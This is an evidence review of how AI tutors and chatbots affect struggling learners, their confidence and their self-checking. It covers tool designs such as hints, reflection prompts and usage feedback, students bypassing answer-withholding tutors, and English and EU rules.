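Struggling students may fail to use AI well even when they know how they should use it. One participant described ChatGPT as more of a personal tutor than a source of answers, and asked it for instructions without the full solution, but it supplied both. The student read the first instruction, then scrolled down and copied the code. The student later asked the researcher how a loop stops, even though the finished program passed every test.

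"Widening gap" is a debatable name for what happened, because the gap in finished work narrowed. Twenty of the 21 students finished with AI, whereas 11 of 31 had run out of time on the same problem in the earlier study without it. Prather and colleagues mean a gap in understanding. The students who failed in the earlier study knew they had failed, but most of those who struggled while using AI seemed to think they understood more than they did. That would be false confidence among weaker students, much as the reviews describe. However, the researchers inferred it from what students said and did, without giving an unaided test afterwards or asking students to predict a score.

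The evidence is also dated. Copilot often suggested code for the wrong problem, which a current model would rarely do on a beginner's exercise. A struggling student today would probably see fewer misleading suggestions, but she could also finish the exercise in a minute without realizing that she didn't understand it.

Other research on programmers has the same weakness. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) reports that the best performers pasted 83.9% less Copilot code than lower performers, and suggests that they judged it more critically. They may also have pasted less because they could write the code themselves. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study by Bo and colleagues in which students debugged machine-learning code with AI. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did better, while the others asked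 open-ended questions and followed the AI down unproductive paths. But students who understand a problem would probably do better without AI too. To show that AI widens the gap, researchers need to compare strong and weak students both with and without it.

Evidence on this question is scarce. In *Beyond the Benefits*, Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 224 papers on the harms of AI in computing education. They cite only two works as empirical evidence of a widening gap, and note that many of the papers described harms hypothetically.

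### No study of pace

None of these researchers measured how fast students normally work and then tested whether AI affected the slower ones more. Prather and colleagues came closest by recording how long each student took to write the program. Students who took longer tended to have lower course grades (r = −0.727) and more metacognitive difficulties (r = 0.693).

Time was in fact more closely related to the difficulties than grades were. A partial correlation estimates how two things would be related among people who were equal on a third. For grades and the new difficulties, among students who took the same time, it is:

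(−0.503 + 0.727 × 0.729) / √((1 − 0.727²)(1 − 0.729²)) ≈ 0.06

The correlation between time on the task and the new difficulties is 0.729, and the relationship between grades and difficulties practically disappears once time is taken into account. This doesn't show that slow learners are at greater risk, because the difficulties themselves take up time. A student who spends 20 minutes on the wrong problem will finish late even if she isn't usually slow.

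AI can also change how fast students work. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a randomized experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students on a math practice platform. Students with AI support progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions than those without it, but answered a higher share of them correctly. A student's pace with the tool therefore partly reflects the tool's effect, which makes it an unreliable way to identify slow learners. A better test would time students on unaided work beforehand, then compare slow and fast students with similar knowledge. Until someone does this, there is no direct evidence for or against the part of the claim about slower learners, although "slower" may have been used loosely to mean low-achieving.

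### Low achievers outside the laboratory

Low achievers can learn from AI tutors in ordinary schools. In the Tennessee trial described in *One Click Away*, students who were behind made small gains in remedial math sessions. The gains resembled those from Khan Academy practice, so the AI tutor itself may have added little. The trial didn't include stronger students, so it can't show whether low achievers benefit more or less than others.

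Barshay describes a study of Goblins, a math practice website with an AI tutor that can talk and draw on a virtual whiteboard. An Arizona school district offered it to 6,000 middle-school students in the 2025–26 school year and encouraged teachers to use it with those who were struggling. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. About half the students practiced this much, and the site seemed to reach some who are often hard to engage, including English learners and students with disabilities.

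The study was not randomized, so the students who practiced most may have been more motivated, which would make Goblins look better than it is. If teachers gave it mainly to students who were falling behind, it could look worse than it is. The gain is also an average over everyone who practiced enough, so it doesn't show whether struggling students gained, or gained more than others.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* estimates a larger loss among first-generation college students at the University of Maryland, but describes the impact across groups only as "potentially" different. This caution is right because few instructors took part and few students opened the assistant. First-generation status also differs from all four traits, since a first-generation student may be quick, confident and at the top of the class.

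A three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, summarized in *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the pattern the reviews describe. AI improved the drafting of junior lawyers more than that of senior ones. On a later task without AI, however, the advantage was concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. The juniors seem to have retained less of the benefit, but this result doesn't show that their skills declined.

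Experience does not reliably protect people either. Riva and colleagues also cite a study of trained specialists who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. They found growths in 28.4% of examinations before they started using AI, but in only 22.4% of those they later did without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

### Confidence in oneself and confidence in AI

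The main evidence on self-confidence comes from workers, not students. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, people rated their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the result. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples.

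Lee and colleagues found that workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. This supports the idea that less confident people check less. But people who are confident at a familiar task are usually also skilled at it, and Lee and colleagues did not test the workers' skill. The workers who checked more may have done so because they knew what to look for. Confident people may also be more willing to describe their own thinking as critical.

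If skill explains the result, raising students' confidence without improving their skill would make them overconfident and would not protect them.

Among the novice programmers, those who made more negative remarks about their own ability had more metacognitive difficulties (r = 0.552). They made these remarks while struggling, so the difficulties may have caused the doubts. Students with low confidence could still overestimate their own contribution afterwards. One student said during the session, "I gave up too soon. I am a failure," but later told the interviewer that ChatGPT had helped confirm an initial solution, when it had supplied the solution.

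Low performers do not necessarily become the most overconfident, either. People who do badly on a test usually overestimate their scores the most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues found that this effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT.

Riva and colleagues report an evaluation in which using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, raised trust in them more among less skilled workers than among more skilled ones. They suggest that trust might grow fastest where it is least justified, but stress that nobody has tested this.

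A survey of 404 education students at the University of the Basque Country directly addresses self-regulation. The university's press release, *Self-regulation is key to lowering overconfidence in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "overconfidence" to mean trusting AI's answers too much. A student can do that and still have a modest opinion of her own knowledge, so the survey is more relevant to automation bias than to false confidence.

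Students who persevered and learned from their mistakes were less likely to rely on AI uncritically, but students with clearer goals trusted it more. Héctor Galindo-Domínguez, who led the research, says they use AI to reach their goals faster. The survey can't show that self-regulation lowers overreliance, although the title of the press release implies that it does. Students who rely on AI for everything also get fewer chances to persevere, so the causation may run the other way.

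Still, the opposite results for goals and perseverance are a reason not to treat weak self-regulation as a single risk. A student with clear goals but little perseverance might be the most likely to accept whatever the chatbot gives her, yet she could have an average total score on a self-regulation questionnaire.

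## Can tool design or training keep learners checking their own work?

Changing a tool's design can reduce a harm and also show what causes it. If two chatbots run on the same model and reply equally fast at any hour, but students learn less only with the one that gives full solutions, then speed and constant availability are not enough to cause the harm. The math trial by Bastani and colleagues found this pattern. Exam scores fell with the ordinary chatbot but not with the version that gave hints.

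That result fits the view that a tool's effect depends on how students use it. But students with the hints still overrated their results, so a design can protect learning without making students better judges of what they know. Few researchers have measured both effects.

### Making students wait or try first

Fischer and colleagues found no benefit from delaying students' access to an AI tutor. They had expected the delay to help, as it should if early access were the problem. Students in their trial studied an economics text for 25 minutes. One group had the tutor throughout, another got it after ten minutes, and a third had only the text. On the unaided test, students with constant access scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

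The gap of 0.21 SD between the two AI groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066), although the abstract describes it as significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.42 SD in favor of constant access, so waiting may have done harm and is unlikely to have helped much. Students who waited sent a burst of long messages as soon as the chat opened, while the others started slowly and used the tutor more over time. The waiting group also had ten minutes less with the tutor, which may explain part of the gap.

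This is evidence against the idea that having the tutor available causes harm, at least over 25 minutes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of making students try first, because reading a text is not an attempt at a problem. The tutor also couldn't do the students' work for them, since their only task was to understand the text.

Requiring an attempt has a clearer rationale. If Ruth had to submit her own delete function before the chatbot would discuss one, she would get some practice and evidence of what she can do. But a real attempt is hard to enforce. A student can submit one line of nonsense to unlock the answer, and several students in the physics trials by Dai and colleagues skipped the attempt their instructions called for.

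*Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder requirement in an online programming course at the University of Michigan. When students asked for an AI hint, some had to write a short reflection before seeing it, some wrote one afterwards, and some just got the hint. Those who wrote first produced better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints. In a second trial, students whose reflection prompts gave specific guidance also wrote better reflections, but were less satisfied with the hints, than students given open-ended prompts.

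Immediate performance did not differ between the groups in either trial. Students could get hints while they worked, so this result does not show whether the reflections helped them learn. The drop in satisfaction still matters, because a company that tunes its tutor to please users would probably remove the prompts. Choi and colleagues plausibly warn that putting satisfaction first can undermine deeper learning, but they did not show that the less satisfied students learned more.

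### Hints and questions in place of solutions

A tutor that withholds solutions can still explain a concept, point to the faulty line or answer with a question. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tutors, all running GPT-4o, with 132 students in an introductory Python course. Two gave brief, direct explanations and two only asked questions. One tutor of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat.

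Students were least satisfied with the tutor that could see their code but only asked questions. They rated its help in completing the tasks at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the other three. Perhaps questions are most annoying when the tutor clearly has enough information to answer. The question-only tutor that couldn't see the code got better ratings, but students sent it 11 messages per problem, about twice as many as they sent any other tutor.

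Afterwards, the students explained in writing a bug they had just fixed. Students using the worst-rated tutor gave complete explanations least often, though the difference was not significant. The trial found no sign that the extra friction improved understanding, but one written answer is a weak test. All the tutors withheld solutions, so the trial can't show whether withholding them helps.

Eastwood and colleagues cite more encouraging results from Tran and colleagues, who found that slower conversations built around questions led to larger learning gains, especially for students with less prior knowledge. Faster conversations helped more advanced students early on but were followed by poorer retention. This is some evidence that pace matters, but the questions in the slower conversations may have made the difference instead.

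The form of the help may matter in other subjects too. *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026) reports a classroom study in which students who used a chatbot more did worse on exams, but those who used a tool that reviewed their own proofs did not. This fits the distinction between answers on request and feedback on an attempt. The finding is only a correlation, though, and struggling students may have turned to the chatbot more often.

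Help can also fade as a student improves, so that she gradually takes over the checking. The trial by Darvishi and colleagues did not test fading, although it is sometimes read as evidence on it. Students in the trial wrote worse reviews after losing their AI prompts, but they lost all the prompts at once after four weeks, whether or not they were ready. A fair trial of fading would withdraw each prompt only after the student had begun to do without it, and then compare her unaided work with that of students who had kept the prompts until the test.

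### Feedback on the learner's own use of AI

All these remedies restrict the tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes researchers trying to change what learners ask for while leaving the help unrestricted. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practice ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem. Those with an AI assistant got guidance by default and a complete answer only if they explicitly asked for one.

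After every problem, one group saw a short message that another AI model had written from the record of their chat. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding in the next problem. The messages never told people how much help to request. If Ruth had used such a tool, the message might have said that she had not practiced choosing how to identify the entry because the assistant chose for her, and suggested that she notice whether she could explain the choice.

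Another group earned ten points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. A fourth group with AI got both the messages and this point system, and a fifth group had no AI.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
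|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback messages | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The messages roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, where 1 means no difference). They raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Averaged over the groups, people who saw the messages scored about 65.5% on the six-question test, compared with 60% for those who had AI without them, a difference of a third of a question.

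The evidence for both effects is modest. The researchers had properly preregistered one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, and these gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.06. The prediction was reasonable, but a repeat could well find a smaller effect or none.

Fewer requests for answers can explain only part of the better scores. People who saw the messages asked for full answers on about 5 percentage points fewer problems. Across all the groups with AI, each 10-point increase in such requests went with 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. Even if the requests caused that whole difference, which is doubtful because weaker people ask for more answers, the messages should have produced an odds ratio of only:

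(1 / 0.68)^0.5 ≈ 1.21

The rest of the 1.51 may be luck, or the messages may have helped in another way, perhaps by making people pay more attention to the solutions.

People used the assistant differently after seeing the messages, but they did not become noticeably better at predicting their scores or telling which of their answers were right. The messages seem to have worked mainly by interrupting a habit. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with the messages as without them, but after asking for one, they asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with the messages and 70% without them. Some may also have wanted to look more diligent after reading that the assistant had done most of the work.

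Points had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test performance. They made people use the assistant less overall, and possibly ask for fewer hints, even though hints carried no points penalty. Rewarding learners for avoiding AI may therefore discourage good uses as well as bad ones.

The experiment is less useful as a test of what causes harm, because the group with AI alone showed no clear harm. It scored only three points lower than the group without AI, a difference well within chance. The researchers suggest that having to ask for a full answer protected people, since fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did so. If they are right, a small change in the default provides much of the protection, even when the assistant is instant and always available. Confirming this would require another group whose assistant gave full answers without being asked. The test also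 came right after a short practice session, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts.

People who were less confident that they could do the task asked for full answers more often. There was no evidence that the messages helped them less than they helped other people.

### Confidence ratings and forced reflection

Students who record how sure they are before they see any feedback cannot easily tell themselves afterwards that they had doubts. If a student wrote "90% sure" and her answer was wrong, she can see exactly where her monitoring failed.

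*How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, Karger and Ravi, 2025) describes a practice exam system used in a biology course with 1,002 students at the University of California, Davis. Students had to rate their confidence and explain their answer for every multiple-choice question, and they got feedback after finishing the whole exam. The system randomly varied the feedback from question to question, either only marking the answer right or wrong or also adding textbook links, comments from GPT-4o, or both.

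The kind of feedback made no significant difference. On the matching questions in the real midterms, average scores ranged only from 72.6% to 74.5%. Based on a survey with 279 responses and interviews with 19 students, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the confidence ratings and explanations mattered more than the AI comments. But every student had to provide ratings and explanations, so the study had no group without them for comparison.

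The interviews suggest how the confidence ratings might work. Students said they paid most attention to feedback that contradicted their confidence, especially when they had felt certain and were wrong. Writing an explanation made one student realize they had no reason for their answer. Others wrote filler to get past the requirement, or always chose the middle of the confidence scale.

In the survey, 82% said practicing with the system had made them more confident about those topics on the midterm. Ahmad and colleagues present this as a benefit, but it could equally be false confidence. Higher confidence ratings did go with better exam performance. To find out whether requiring the ratings improves calibration, they would need to require them from only some students, then have everyone predict an exam score.

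Reflection also takes time that a student could spend on practice. *Benefit or Bottleneck?*, a study by Paulo Carvalho and Michael Asher of Carnegie Mellon University, measured this trade-off. According to its abstract, the researchers randomly assigned people to practice Python with personalized AI feedback, or to do the same and also explain their mistakes in writing. Writing explanations doubled the time people spent on feedback, cut the number of problems they practiced by 40%, and did not improve performance on any measure. People who didn't write explanations did better at the end of the session, though their advantage on new kinds of problems was small and not statistically significant.

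Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflection Prompts Can Slow Down Learning, CMU Study Shows* explains that the participants were adults who had only eight minutes for the activity. With so little time, almost anything that takes time from practice will look bad. But the explanations did not make each problem more instructive either, perhaps because the AI feedback had already explained the mistake. Both practice groups outperformed people who watched a good instructional video by 0.66 to 0.93 SD, so rapid AI feedback on their own attempts did not stop the practice groups from learning.

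Reflection can help when it does not compete with practice. Choi and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Kumar and colleagues in which an AI model guided computer science students through a reflection after a lesson. Those students did better than others on a test two weeks later. They also became more confident, which may have been justified.

Students may ignore feedback that asks them to reflect without telling them what is wrong. Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025), in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, ran a semester-long trial with 329 students in a design and programming course at the University of Queensland. The students wrote study materials for one another, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI model commented on their drafts. It gave one group specific corrections, another group only questions to consider, and a hybrid group some of each.

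| AI feedback | Drafts that students revised | Confidence in the work (1–5) | Quality of the work (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 21.1% | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Questions only | 12.1% | 3.25 | 3.72 |
| Hybrid | 27.5% | 3.55 | 3.75 |

Students who got only questions revised their drafts significantly less often than either of the other groups. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that many of them thought about the questions and decided not to revise, because they spent about as long on the task as the others. The differences in time were not significant, but that doesn't show that the groups spent equal time, and the estimate for this group was the lowest, at 87 seconds compared with 108 for students who got corrections. The group probably included both students who thought about the questions and students who submitted without doing so.

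Neither confidence nor quality differed significantly, so the extra revisions do not seem to have improved the work much. The hybrid feedback also did not reliably beat plain corrections. Counting revisions is therefore a poor way to judge feedback. A student who makes every change the AI proposes without checking will look more engaged than one who checks a bad suggestion and rejects it.

### Teaching students to question AI

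Training is attractive because students can apply it to any tool. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then practiced predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply, and deciding whether to ask again.

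Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's replies more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

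The pupils' behavior changed, but their answers to questionnaires about themselves didn't predict how they handled the chatbot. Their scores also had almost no correlation with performance (0.01 for the questionnaire about AI and 0.04 for the one about metacognition).

It is less clear that the workshop taught pupils to tell good prompts from bad. Trained pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts, and the drop was not significantly larger for the incomplete ones, so they may have become warier of suggested prompts in general. Wariness alone can lead to worse answers. Untrained pupils who replaced a complete prompt with their own usually got worse answers, while trained pupils did not.

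Clerc and colleagues could not randomize individual pupils, so the school's timetable decided which classes attended. If one of those classes was already stronger in science, that could explain the difference in scores. The researchers also did not collect the conversations, so they could not tell whether pupils asked follow-up questions to challenge an answer or just to get a fuller one to copy. Because pupils had the chatbot throughout, the study shows that they used it better but does not show whether they learned more science or could check their own understanding without it.

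Short training does not always work. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, in which a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Skitka's lesson on automation errors reduced such mistakes in her flight simulator but did not eliminate them.

### When students turn the guardrails off

A tool that withholds answers protects only the students who don't bypass that restriction. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave 885 programming students a chatbot that withheld solutions unless they pressed a button marked "See Solution". Half of the students pressed it on at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it on all three.

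Students who never used the button averaged 73 on supervised exams, those who used it once or twice averaged 72 or 73, and those who used it every time averaged 66. Students in the bottom quarter of the class were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to use it on every problem. They may have needed it more, so the exam results don't show that the button harmed anyone's learning.

The 50% figure may overstate how many students want to escape guardrails. The instructors had told students they were welcome to use every feature, and some pressed the button out of curiosity. The guarded chatbot also didn't have the text of the problem, but the button sent it to the model, so some students may have wanted better help more than a finished answer. Students also cited time pressure, but those who started on the last day were no more likely to press the button than those who started several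 days earlier.

If a tutor has no such button, students can open another chatbot. In the trial of four tutors, 15% of students said they had done so, most often because the tutor's guidance was inadequate. The share was 23% (seven of 30) for the unpopular tutor that could see students' code but only asked questions, though this difference could be due to chance. Eastwood and colleagues excluded students who had never used their assigned tutor, so the true share who used another chatbot may be higher.

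A university lecturer describes the same problem in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026). For a class of about fifteen, the lecturer built a tutor that asked questions and withheld answers. It was excellent for students who were willing to engage, but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an ordinary chatbot was "two browser tabs away". The lecturer then changed the assessment so that students had to defend their work in a one-to-one conversation. Students can still use AI at home, but they have a reason to check beforehand whether they understand what they hand in.

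Learners who know the risk of relying on AI may still do it. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on both the Turkish math trial and the chess study, compares an AI tutor to a jar of cookies in the kitchen. "Self-regulation is hard, even when you know something isn't good for you," Knowledge at Wharton quotes her as saying. A chess program can control when a player gets help because it tracks every move, but a school's AI tutor can't track what a student does on her phone.

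Teachers do not always restrict the AI when they can. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) reports on a pilot in which schoolteachers wrote the instructions for their pupils' AI conversations. Only 30% of the instructions explicitly restricted the AI, and only 20% barred it from giving direct answers.

### Official rules

England now expects the makers of school products to set such limits themselves. The government published its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025), in January 2025 and added a section on cognitive development on 19 January 2026. Under the current text, products should not give final answers or full solutions by default. They should start with hints, ask learners to try a first step or explain what they understand, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". They should also record when learners hand their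 thinking over to the tool, for instance by clicking a button that reveals the solution, and report this to teachers.

The standards are guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges, and they do not cover the general chatbots that students use at home. The minister's claim in *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* that they prevent AI from acting as a substitute for cognitive development is therefore too strong. The standards also go further than the evidence in places. Hints have protected exam scores in at least one large trial, but the tutor in Fischer and colleagues' experiment answered questions freely from the start, and students learned more with it. The experiment with feedback messages supports showing learners how they themselves use AI. Reporting this to a teacher may work differently, since a student who knows that the school's tutor is counting her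 requests has one more reason to use another chatbot.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. In education, high-risk systems include those that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor students for cheating during tests. The article therefore concerns a teacher who reviews grades proposed by AI, not a student who accepts a chatbot's explanation. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start in education on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.
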